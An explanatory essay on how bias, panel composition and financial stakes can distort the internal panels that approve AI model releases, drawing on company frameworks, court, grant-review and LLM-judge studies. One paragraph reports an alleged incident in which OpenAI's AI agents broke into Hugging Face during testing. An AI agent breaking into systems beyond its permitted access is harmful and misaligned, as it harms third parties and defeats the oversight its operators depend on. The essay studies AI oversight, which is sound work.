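# Bias in review panels that sign off on AI model releases

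## How AI companies approve a release, and what bias in a panel means

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A small group of people, the release panel, then judges whether the test results and planned protections are good enough, and recommends or decides whether the company releases the model. The sign-off is the recorded approval that a release needs from a reviewer, a panel or management.

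Members of these panels may favor release because the company employs them and earns money when the model ships. Their professional backgrounds, the wording of the question and the order in which people speak could also bias their judgments. Companies publish little about how their panels deliberate, so most of the evidence comes from drug advisory committees, courts, grant panels and peer review.

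### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's release procedure. It covers three areas of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI has defined two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which it must have stronger safeguards in place. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the cybersecurity threshold.

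OpenAI's release process begins with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand which suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the scores and notes on how to interpret them into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders from several functions. SAG then makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside body. This is the first point at which reviewers' bias could change the result, since two groups could weigh the tests' weaknesses differently when given the same scores.

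For a model over a threshold, SAG needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The report matches each to specific protections, gives the evidence that the protections work, estimates the remaining risk and notes gaps in the information. SAG also considers what comparable models from other companies already make possible. SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

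The Safeguards Report comes close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In training guidelines that The Indian Express covered in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (September 2026), OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover release, but a release panel faces the same difficulty. Its members are judging an argument with known gaps, and much of their work is deciding how much those gaps matter.

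SAG sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the current version, describes the same roles for SAG and leadership.

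SAG depends on the people who prepare its evidence, and there are conflicting accounts of whether their team still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### Who appoints the panel

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI Leadership appoints the members of SAG and its chair. Members serve one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, and OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster".

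So the person who receives the recommendation has chosen the people who write it, decides within a year whether they stay, and can go ahead without them. This does not prove that the panel is biased, since a chief executive who wanted early warning of trouble might well pick strict reviewers, and OpenAI says short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But a member who objects repeatedly has no guarantee of staying, and outsiders cannot tell whether leadership has reappointed people for their judgment or for their agreement.

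Before any release comes up for review, SAG also approves the threat models (descriptions of how a capability could lead to harm) on which OpenAI bases its thresholds. In doubtful cases, it decides whether the framework covers a model at all. Bias in either decision would not appear in a count of release recommendations, since a model outside the framework, for example, never comes up for one.

The appointment rules date from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI still relied on them a year later. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets new Californian and European rules, refers to Appendix B for deployment governance. It also says that OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from SAG and from external experts "as available and appropriate". The rules may change, since OpenAI wrote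 in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. In a company update of 18 August 2026, two weeks before it placed Astra at Critical, OpenAI was still looking to develop the framework further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes safeguards from training through deployment. Under these, determinations may go to SAG for review, and the board's safety committee oversees them. The word "may" makes this looser than the 2025 wording, under which SAG reviews the reports on every deployment in scope. It is unclear whether the change in wording reflects a different practice for releases.

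The board committee is somewhat more removed from the chief executive. It is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and also covers OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, will join. But the committee's power applies after leadership has made a decision, and Appendix B does not require its consent to an ordinary release.

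### Advising, deciding and voting

At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, two officers make the final decision. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July 2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report and the company collects criticism of it from other staff. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance.

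The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. The board and the trust must approve the decision if the case for release relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already create. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so not every release coincides with one. A publicly deployed model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed requires a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving deployment decisions.

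Other companies also make the decision internally. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as of 2025, a corporate governance body judges before general release whether the safety case is adequate. Under Amazon's framework of the same year, senior leadership reviews the evaluation of the safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision.

SAG is therefore an advisory panel, whereas Anthropic's two officers decide, so bias has different consequences in the two arrangements. A chief executive who knows that the advisers are too lenient can discount their advice, but one who shares their bias will add to it, and the file will show only that everybody agreed. To find out whether bias entered at the recommendation or at the final decision, an investigator would need a separate record of each. When two officers decide together, there may be only one record, and Anthropic's procedure for Risk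 Reports has no rule for a disagreement between them.

A panel also does not have to vote. Appendix B sets no majority rule or quorum for SAG, and the chair can decide what the members leave unresolved. Many committees talk until nobody objects, then record a consensus. Suppose seven members of a panel favour release at the start and five oppose it. An immediate vote would be recorded as 7 to 5. If the five give way after an hour's discussion, the minutes show a unanimous decision, and no one can later find out about the original split unless somebody wrote it down.

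### Bias and noise

A panel is biased when its judgments lean in one direction and the evidence on the model does not explain why. Bias differs from noise, in which judgments of the same case vary with no consistent direction.

An invented example shows the difference between them. Two panels of five people read the same file and estimate the probability that a model would enable a novice to make a known biological weapon. Assume that the correct estimate from the file is 20 per cent, though nobody could know this in practice, and that the company requires stronger safeguards above 15 per cent.

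| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (per cent) | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 5, 10, 20, 30, 35 |
| Average | 10 | 20 |
| Average error (bias) | −10 points | 0 |
| Scatter around the average (standard deviation) | 0.6 points | 11.4 points |
| Members who put the model above 15 per cent | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

An observer who took agreement as a sign of quality would trust Panel A, which is unanimous but wrong, over Panel B, which reaches the right decision by a single vote.

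The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the estimates and the right answer. It divides exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation in the table. Panel A scores 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, and Panel B scores 0 + 130 = 130. By this measure, a reviewer picked at random from Panel B does worse than one from Panel A. But Panel B's average estimate is more accurate than Panel A's, because its high and low estimates cancel.

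Panel B's errors cancel exactly only because the example was built that way. When real reviewers make unrelated errors, the typical error that noise leaves in their average shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers. The average of five people with Panel B's scatter would typically miss by about 5 points, and the average of twenty by about 2.5. Adding members who share Panel A's lean would leave its average 10 points too low, so enlarging a panel reduces noise but not a bias that all its members share.

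Establishing bias in a real panel requires many files. Panel A might be 10 points low on this model and 10 points high on the next, in which case it has no constant lean.

Some leans are also deliberate. OpenAI states that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Reviewers who follow that practice will judge more models to have crossed the threshold than their best estimates would suggest, for the reasonable reason that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The Preparedness Framework may push the other way by instructing SAG to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm. Critics can read and dispute both policies. Because both shift decisions for reasons other than the evidence on a particular model, anyone measuring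 bias has to account for them first and then look at what remains.

Reviewers also differ in how much risk they will tolerate. Two reviewers may both read the file correctly, put the chance of serious misuse at 3 per cent, and still vote differently because one would accept 5 per cent and the other only 1. A vote for or against release combines a reviewer's estimate of the danger with the amount of danger they will accept, and nobody can recover the two from the vote alone.

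### What a gap between two groups can show

Much of the research on committees compares groups, such as members with and without a financial stake. A difference between two groups does not by itself show which one is biased, or whether both are. Suppose a company's employees review 20 models and recommend releasing 16, while outside reviewers of the same models recommend releasing 12. If the evidence supported releasing 12, the employees were too lenient. If it supported releasing 16, the outside reviewers were too strict. If it supported releasing 10, both groups were too lenient, the employees more so.

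The gap may have causes other than bias. Employees often see confidential material that outsiders do not, and the two groups may have understood "safe enough" differently. A fairer test would give both groups the same files, the same question and the same level of acceptable risk. If a gap persists over many files, something other than the files is influencing at least one group. It could be loyalty or fear, but it could also be knowledge, since a virologist may read a laboratory result better than a product manager does.

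Finding out which group is wrong requires a standard independent of both, such as later events or test files for which the organisers know the answer. Later events are a weak standard for releases because nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done if released. The midpoint between the groups is not a valid standard either. In the example, a panel split evenly between employees and outsiders would arrive at about 14 releases, but that number could still be wrong.

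Experimenters can test for some kinds of bias without knowing the correct decision on any model by changing a detail that should not affect the decision. For example, they could give two randomly chosen groups of reviewers the same file with a different company's name on the cover. If approval rates differ reliably, the name influenced the votes, which shows bias. The experimenters still cannot tell which approval rate is closer to correct.

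### What the public can see

For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each area and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond the High capability threshold, OpenAI also commits to publishing details of the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this material. Internally, it documents the decision and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), so a record of the group's advice should exist. Employees can ask for a summary of the testing results and SAG's recommendation. The list of public disclosures does not include how SAG's members split or whether leadership followed their advice.

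Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report and gives the final, unredacted version to at least 200 employees. It also commits to a third-party review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could confirm that every step took place even if every judgment was biased in the same direction. Neither company commits in its governance rules to publishing votes, which are the basic data in studies of other committees.

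Investigators with legal powers also report difficulty in getting internal material. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. A company spokesperson replied, in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident. The complaint's claims are allegations about incidents during testing, so they are only indirect evidence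 about release decisions.

More of the evidence that panels read may soon become public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from within the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms provide for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The initial assessments cover models during training and internal use. They could show whether the evidence that reaches SAG is sound, but they do not cover how its members weigh that evidence.

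## Choosing reviewers: how background and panel mix shift votes

How reviewers weigh the evidence depends partly on their backgrounds. Their votes also depend on the rest of the panel, since a reviewer who would have objected alone may approve when everyone else does. An organiser choosing a panel therefore has to consider both influences.

Outsiders cannot measure how reviewers' backgrounds or the mix of a panel affect votes on AI releases, because companies almost never publish those votes. US federal appeals courts do publish their judges' votes, and researchers have studied them for decades.

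### Judges and their colleagues

The US Courts of Appeals hear most cases in panels of three judges assigned largely at random. Panels with different mixes of judges therefore receive similar cases on average, so a consistent difference in their rulings must come from the judges.

Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 votes, mostly in areas of law where they expected politics to matter, such as affirmative action and environmental regulation. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a stand-in for the judge's politics, and coded each vote as liberal or conservative by a fixed rule. In a sex discrimination case, for instance, a vote to give the plaintiff any relief counted as liberal.

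Over the whole sample, Democratic appointees voted liberal 51 per cent of the time and Republican appointees 38 per cent, a gap of 13 points. The party of the other two judges on the panel mattered about as much. Judges of either party voted liberal 14 points more often when they sat with two Democratic appointees than when they sat with two Republican appointees. The table leaves out three areas of law in which the judges' politics made little or no difference.

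| Share of liberal votes (per cent) | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican appointee | 30 | 35 | 44 |
| Democratic appointee | 45 | 51 | 63 |

A Republican appointee with two Democratic colleagues voted almost exactly like a Democratic appointee with two Republican colleagues. Predicting a judge's vote from their own party alone would have missed about half of what could be predicted.

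The mix also changed the rulings. Across all the areas studied, panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result in 34 per cent of cases. The figure was 39 per cent for panels with one Democratic appointee, 50 per cent with two and 61 per cent with three. The rate was therefore 11 points lower when a Republican appointee sat with two Democratic appointees than when all three judges were Democratic appointees, even though the two could have outvoted the Republican appointee every time.

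Sunstein and colleagues suggest several reasons why a judge without the votes to win might still have an effect. People who agree with one another tend to become more extreme as they talk, and a single outsider may interrupt this, or point out a precedent that the others would have overlooked or ignored. But the lone judge is under pressure too, and may sign the majority's opinion because the others were persuasive or because a dissent didn't seem worth the trouble, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

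Judges' own party and their colleagues' party did not affect votes in every area of law. In criminal appeals, Republican appointees sided with the defendant in 33 per cent of votes and Democratic appointees in 36 per cent, and the colleagues' party made no difference. In abortion cases the gap was large, with Republican appointees taking the pro-choice side in 49 per cent of votes and Democratic appointees in 70 per cent. But the researchers concluded that colleagues had little influence in these cases, apparently because judges voted according to their convictions. Capital punishment cases showed the same pattern.

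How a reviewer's background shifts their vote, and by how much, therefore depends on the question. If engineers and policy staff disagree about one type of risk, an organiser cannot assume that they will disagree about another.

The sample was chosen to reveal political voting, so its gaps are probably larger than those in ordinary cases. In *Judges Judging Judges*, a 2024 working paper revised in March 2026, Cohen and Dehejia examined how often panels reversed the trial judge in more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020, including routine ones. They estimated that, in published cases after 2000, panels of three Republican appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 39 per cent of the time. The rate was 1.5 percentage points higher with one Democratic appointee on the panel, 4.5 points higher with two and 8.9 points higher with three.

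They also found that panels were easier on trial judges from their own side. After 2000, panels of three Democratic appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 1.6 points more often than Democratic-appointed ones, and panels of three Republican appointees favored their own side by 1.3 points. A release panel also reviews other people's work, often that of colleagues in the same company, so it may be worth checking whether reviewers go easier on tests from their own department. A bias of one or two points would be hard to detect in the small number of releases a company makes each year.

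All these comparisons depend on how the courts assign judges. Cohen and Dehejia cite earlier checks that found assignment was not perfectly random, but that the departures had technical causes generally unrelated to politics. Their own checks found that panels and cases were matched as if by chance. AI companies have no comparable way of assigning reviewers. If the same group reviews every model, an investigator cannot see how another group would have voted on the same files.

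### Influence through votes

Fischman (2015), in *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, argued that judges react to their colleagues' votes rather than their backgrounds. He reanalysed 11 earlier studies and added three new data sets. In almost every type of case, each colleague's vote made a judge about 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way. This effect accounted for nearly all of the influence that earlier researchers had attributed to the colleagues' party, gender or race.

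The figures in the table allow a rough check. When a Republican appointee sits with two other Republican appointees, each of those colleagues votes liberal 30 per cent of the time. When the two colleagues are Democratic appointees, each of them is sitting with one judge from each party and votes liberal 51 per cent of the time. That is a difference of 21 points per colleague. At 40 points per vote, the two together should raise the first judge's liberal share by about

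2 × 0.21 × 40 ≈ 17 points

The actual rise was 14 points, from 30 to 44 per cent. The calculation is crude because the three judges influence one another at the same time, but its result is close enough to make Fischman's explanation plausible.

If Fischman is right, a new member with a different background has little effect on colleagues unless that member also votes differently, or makes clear beforehand that they will. A panel could include many professions and still produce the same unanimous approvals. Fischman reads the 40-point effect as a sign of a strong norm of consensus among judges, and says it raises doubts about theories in which judges reach a result by deliberating or bargaining. In a panel with the same norm, a lone sceptic is likely to go along with the others quite often.

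The figure of 40 points per colleague comes from panels of three. Multiplying it for a release panel of seven does not work, because six colleagues at 40 points each would add up to 240. But the pressure to agree may be stronger in a company. Federal judges hold office for life and can publish a dissent under their own names, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the company's leadership for reappointment every year.

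### Reviewers who know the field

Appeals judges are all lawyers, so we can learn little from the court studies about mixing specialists with non-specialists. Research funding provides better evidence because grant panels face a similar problem. The people who understand a proposal best often work on the same subject and want it to prosper.

The economist Danielle Li studied this at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and details her method in a working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013). A typical NIH committee has 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Up to three members read each application closely. The committee then discusses the stronger applications, and every member scores them in secret. The average score largely determines which projects receive money.

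NIH destroys individual scores after the meeting, so Li had to infer how reviewers had voted from who was present. She linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent and temporary members had similar scientific records, but permanent members had more influence. If applicants cited by more permanent members did better, closeness was the likely cause.

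Each additional permanent panel member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation.

Li also tested whether close reviewers were biased or better informed. A better-informed reviewer should help strong applicants and hurt weak ones, whereas a biased reviewer should help both. She judged an application's strength by citations to articles that matched the proposed research and came out soon after the review. This worked even for many rejected applications, because NIH demands such extensive preliminary results that applicants often publish the work without the grant. She found that close reviewers favoured their own area and were also better at recognising its best projects.

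A simple model in the working paper explains why a committee might accept some partiality. Let U be the value of spending the money elsewhere, and let B be the personal benefit that a reviewer gets from seeing their own field funded. The reviewer recommends an application when

- expected quality > U, if the application is outside the reviewer's field
- expected quality > U − B, if it is inside the field

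The reviewer therefore sets a lower bar for their own field but applies it with better information. If B is small, the committee still gains by following the reviewer's advice. Above a certain size of B, the committee learns nothing useful from a recommendation, so it ignores the reviewer and rejects the application. By this logic, a panel can use a specialist who leans slightly towards release, but not one who would approve almost anything.

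Li's published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. She estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects, measured by citations, by around 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). A release panel might reasonably give up some expertise to reduce partiality, because a poor release decision could injure people who had no part in it, whereas a poor grant wastes money. Nobody has measured how much a release panel would lose by doing so.

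### Why closeness can also make reviewers stricter

An experiment at a US medical school produced the opposite result. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals about hormone-related diseases. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact. The researchers worked alone, and neither they nor the applicants knew each other's identities. The experimenters measured how close a proposal was to a researcher's work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the researcher's publications.

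Closer evaluators gave lower scores. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points higher than the closest, or 0.9 points higher after the experimenters adjusted for each evaluator's general strictness. This was a substantial effect, given that scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. Using only the closest evaluator for each proposal would have moved the average proposal by about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

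Boudreau and colleagues found little sign that professional rivalry explains this pattern. Rivals should be especially harsh on proposals that are nearly identical to their own work, or both close to it and new, but evaluators were not. Scores fell steadily as proposals got closer to an evaluator's own work, and most evaluators behaved alike. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. But they had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so they could not tell whether specialists were too harsh or outsiders too generous.

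Several differences might reconcile the two studies. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, whereas the medical school's evaluators saw only the text and worked alone. Li also measured a link between people, whether the reviewer had cited the applicant, while the experiment measured overlap in subject. Specialists may judge anonymous work in their field harshly but be more lenient when they know whose it is. Having the same proposals judged both with and without names would settle this, but nobody has run that test.

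Release panels are closer to NIH on this point. A company can't hide its name from its own staff, and its internal reviewers will often know who ran the tests. An outside specialist who reads a file without staff names would be closer to the medical school's evaluators.

A specialist who finds flaws in the argument for release can become stricter or more lenient, depending on which part is flawed. Suppose a virologist reads a file on whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If she notices that the tests skipped the stage where the model's advice would be most useful, she will trust the safety case less and become stricter. But she will worry less and become more lenient if she notices that the feared route to a weapon would fail in any real laboratory. The panel's organiser cannot tell in advance how her knowledge will affect her vote.

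The medical school's evaluators also marked down the most unusual proposals, those with many combinations of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The experimenters could not rule out that these proposals were weaker. But they suspect that experts misread ideas that do not fit what they already know, and they argue that adding more evaluators would not help, because all of them would make the same mistake. Specialists on a release panel could similarly misread an ability that no earlier model had, since they formed their expectations on earlier models.

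### AI specialists and generalist forecasters

Specialists and generalists have also disagreed about the dangers of AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

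With a gap of that size, the organiser's choice of members can decide the result, even without any new evidence about AI. For example, if a panel of five reports its middle estimate and every member holds the typical view of their group, three specialists and two generalists would report 3 per cent. Two specialists and three generalists would report 0.38 per cent. If the panel reported its average instead, replacing one specialist with a generalist would matter less, lowering the result from 1.95 to 1.43 per cent.

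Two groups of reviewers can differ on one question and agree on another. For example, both might expect AI to outperform people at most office jobs by the same year, while one expects a catastrophe to follow and the other a boom. A release panel has to judge both what a model can do and how much harm could follow, so an organiser should compare the groups on each question separately.

No outcome can yet show which group was right about extinction, so there is no good reason to fill the panel with either. The groups may also be self-selected, since people who already consider AI dangerous may be more likely to study its dangers, and people who consider it manageable may be more likely to work on building it. An organiser can seat both groups and give the decision-maker their estimates separately, because no member of the imagined panel believed the average of 1.95 per cent.

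Groups that disagree about the chance of extinction by 2100 may still agree about whether to release a model, which is the panel's actual task. Better still, an organiser could test this before filling the seats by giving candidates from each group a few old files on models the company has already released and comparing their answers. If the groups answer alike, balancing them is not worth losing a scarce specialist.

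### AI models as judges

AI developers now leave some judging to language models, which compare other models' answers and support decisions during development. A human panel may therefore receive evidence that an AI judge has already scored. A company could also seat AI models as reviewers. In either case, it would have to choose which models to use.

In *Who Judges Matters* (September 2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models from their own family, meaning the set of models that one developer has built along similar lines. They used four families that anyone can download: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For each of 194 requests, every judge compared answers from each pair of families in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own answers.

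Checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's was a badly misleading test of favouritism here, because it mostly measured answer quality. The Qwen judge looked heavily biased, by 16 points, and the Yi judge almost perfectly fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

The researchers compared how different judges rated the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 per cent support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4 per cent on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 per cent, and the others gave them 42.1 per cent. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The average across all four families was 6.7 points.

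The same problem arises in studies of human reviewers. If employees approve 90 per cent of their own company's models and 70 per cent of a competitor's, they may be biased, or their company's models may be safer. Comparing their votes with outsiders' votes on the same models removes that ambiguity.

Familiarity may explain part of AI judges' favouritism towards text from their own model family. The judges could predict this text more easily, and when the researchers accounted for that, the measured favouritism fell by 61 per cent. The researchers warn that this does not prove familiarity causes the favouritism, since text could be easy to predict and good for the same underlying reason.

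Awuni and colleagues compared other panels with a reference panel of one judge from each of the four families. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different result from the reference panel in 18.5 per cent of comparisons (margin of error 16.4 to 20.8 per cent). Removing one family from the reference panel changed between 2.2 and 13.4 per cent of results, depending on the family.

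Besides favouritism, the order of the answers affected votes. A panel with only a Gemma judge differed from the balanced reference panel in 58.3 per cent of comparisons. The judge seems mostly to have chosen whichever answer it saw first. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its choice in 78.8 per cent of cases. An organiser who saw only the disagreement between the panels might have mistaken it for extreme favouritism and tried to correct the wrong fault.

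These percentages do not apply to votes on releases. The AI judges chose the better of two answers, but the better answer can still be dangerous. A release panel has to decide whether one model meets a fixed standard, and it may have to reject every model it sees. Most of the requests were ordinary chatbot tasks rather than long safety files with missing information, and the judges neither discussed their choices nor faced consequences for them. The study included none of the closed models that leading companies now sell. The balanced panel was only a point of comparison, so its choices were not necessarily correct. On a smaller set of cases where two human annotators agreed, the AI panel matched them only 57.1 per cent of the time.

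The result is still a reason for caution when a company uses one of its own models to grade tests of its next one, because the judge and the candidate would belong to the same family. Adding judges from other developers is a sensible check, but models from different families can still make the same mistakes, so four AI judges may amount to fewer than four independent opinions.

### Mixed panels, random draws and rotation

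An organiser can try to limit bias by reserving seats for different kinds of reviewers, drawing members at random from a pool, or replacing them at regular intervals. Each approach can reduce the panel's expertise. Financial ties are a separate problem that choosing reviewers from different professions will not remove.

The court studies offer some support for mixed panels, since panels with a single judge from the other party issued less one-sided rulings even though that judge could be outvoted. Less one-sided rulings are not always more accurate, though, because a member with the opposite bias can make the result worse when the evidence supports the majority. The organiser also has to decide which characteristics to mix. In US courts, party is an obvious guide to which way a judge leans, but nobody has shown that a release reviewer's job title predicts their vote.

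Giving a seat to a generalist leaves one fewer for specialists. Boudreau and colleagues argue that averaging the opinions of more distant evaluators may not make up for this, because people outside a field miss things that those inside it can see. If a panel of five has only one biologist, the others may not notice when she is wrong about a laboratory result, and they may pressure her into giving way when she is right but alone in her view. A second biologist would help with both problems but leave fewer seats for everyone else.

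Hearing specialists as witnesses and leaving the vote to others would keep them from voting for their own preferences, but they would still choose which facts to present and how to describe them. In the American Economic Association's interview, Li said that it is much harder to get all of an expert's information without the expert's conflicts of interest.

Random selection can also stop people from choosing reviewers to suit the case. At NIH, applicants usually know who most of the permanent members are, suggest a committee and get their first choice. A product team at an AI company could similarly steer its model towards sympathetic reviewers. Nobody can do this if the organiser draws members by lot after the file is complete.

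The draw can still produce a lopsided panel. Suppose a pool of 12 people contains six strict reviewers and six lenient ones. A random panel of three will be all strict or all lenient about 18 per cent of the time. Over many releases the strict and lenient panels would balance out, but a lenient panel could still receive the most dangerous model. The organiser could draw separately from each group, but only after finding out who is strict and who is lenient.

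A random draw can also leave a panel without the expertise a case requires. If the same pool includes two virologists, a random panel of five will include neither of them about 32 per cent of the time. The organiser can prevent this by reserving a seat for a virologist and filling it by a draw among the virologists. But with just two candidates, a product team could guess fairly well who will get the seat. To keep the draw unpredictable, each specialised seat needs several qualified candidates who have access to confidential material and are available at short notice. Who chooses the pool also matters, because a chief executive who fills it with like-minded people will get a like-minded panel from any draw.

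Drawing reviewers at random also lets a company compare panels fairly, as researchers do with the courts, and test statistically whether background affects votes. With only a handful of releases a year, it would need a long time to collect enough decisions. It could get results sooner by having two randomly drawn panels judge the same file, though this would take twice as many experts.

Rotation limits how long any one person's bias can affect decisions. It does less to limit a bias that all members share, particularly if the same person appoints each new member. Existing members' votes can also shift. Cohen and Dehejia found that judges appointed before 2000 also began to favour trial judges from their own side after that year, so new appointments don't fully explain the change.

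Rotating reviewers reduces a panel's experience. If a panel of five replaces everyone each year, all its members start with no experience of previous releases. If it replaces one member a year and each serves for five years, the members average two years' experience just after each change, but a biased member also stays for five years instead of one.

NIH appoints reviewers for long terms and adds temporary members as needed. A company could use temporary seats to bring in a specialist for a single model without changing the whole panel. But in Li's study, temporary members had less influence than permanent ones, despite similar scientific records. A visiting virologist might know the most about the case and still have less effect on the decision than the permanent members.

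## Reviewers' financial interests and how to limit their effect

Reviewers may have a financial stake in a release. Members of a company's own panel may hold shares whose value depends on how quickly the company can sell new models. An external reviewer may own no shares but still hope for another contract or for continued access to unreleased models.

### Shares, bonuses and future work

Employees of AI companies can make large sums by selling their stock. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of it, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), published by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. More than 600 people reportedly took part, averaging nearly $11 million each, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* estimates that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic have sold $14 billion of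 shares privately over five years. Neither figure shows how much safety staff own. No study appears to have linked reviewers' equity in an AI company to their votes on releases, and outsiders could hardly do one while companies keep the votes secret.

Equity does not always favour release. Suppose a reviewer owns $5 million of shares and expects a three-month delay to lower their value by 2 per cent. Delaying the model would cost her $100,000. If she also thinks that a disaster after release would halve the value of the shares, and puts the chance of one at 1 per cent, releasing the model has an expected cost to her of

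0.01 × $2.5 million = $25,000

Her shares therefore give her a financial reason to favour release unless she thinks the chance of disaster is above 4 per cent. If she plans to sell them in a few months, she has even less reason to worry about a disaster that might come later. The share price would not reflect most of the harm to people outside the company.

A bonus for launching on time would give a reviewer a more one-sided incentive, since she would probably keep it whatever happened afterwards. Companies publish little about how they pay their release reviewers, so it is unclear whether any receive such bonuses.

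According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, directors of OpenAI's commercial arm may consider only the company's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. This rule limits the reasons directors may act on but lets them keep any shares they hold, so a director could follow it sincerely and still be influenced by money without noticing.

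### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

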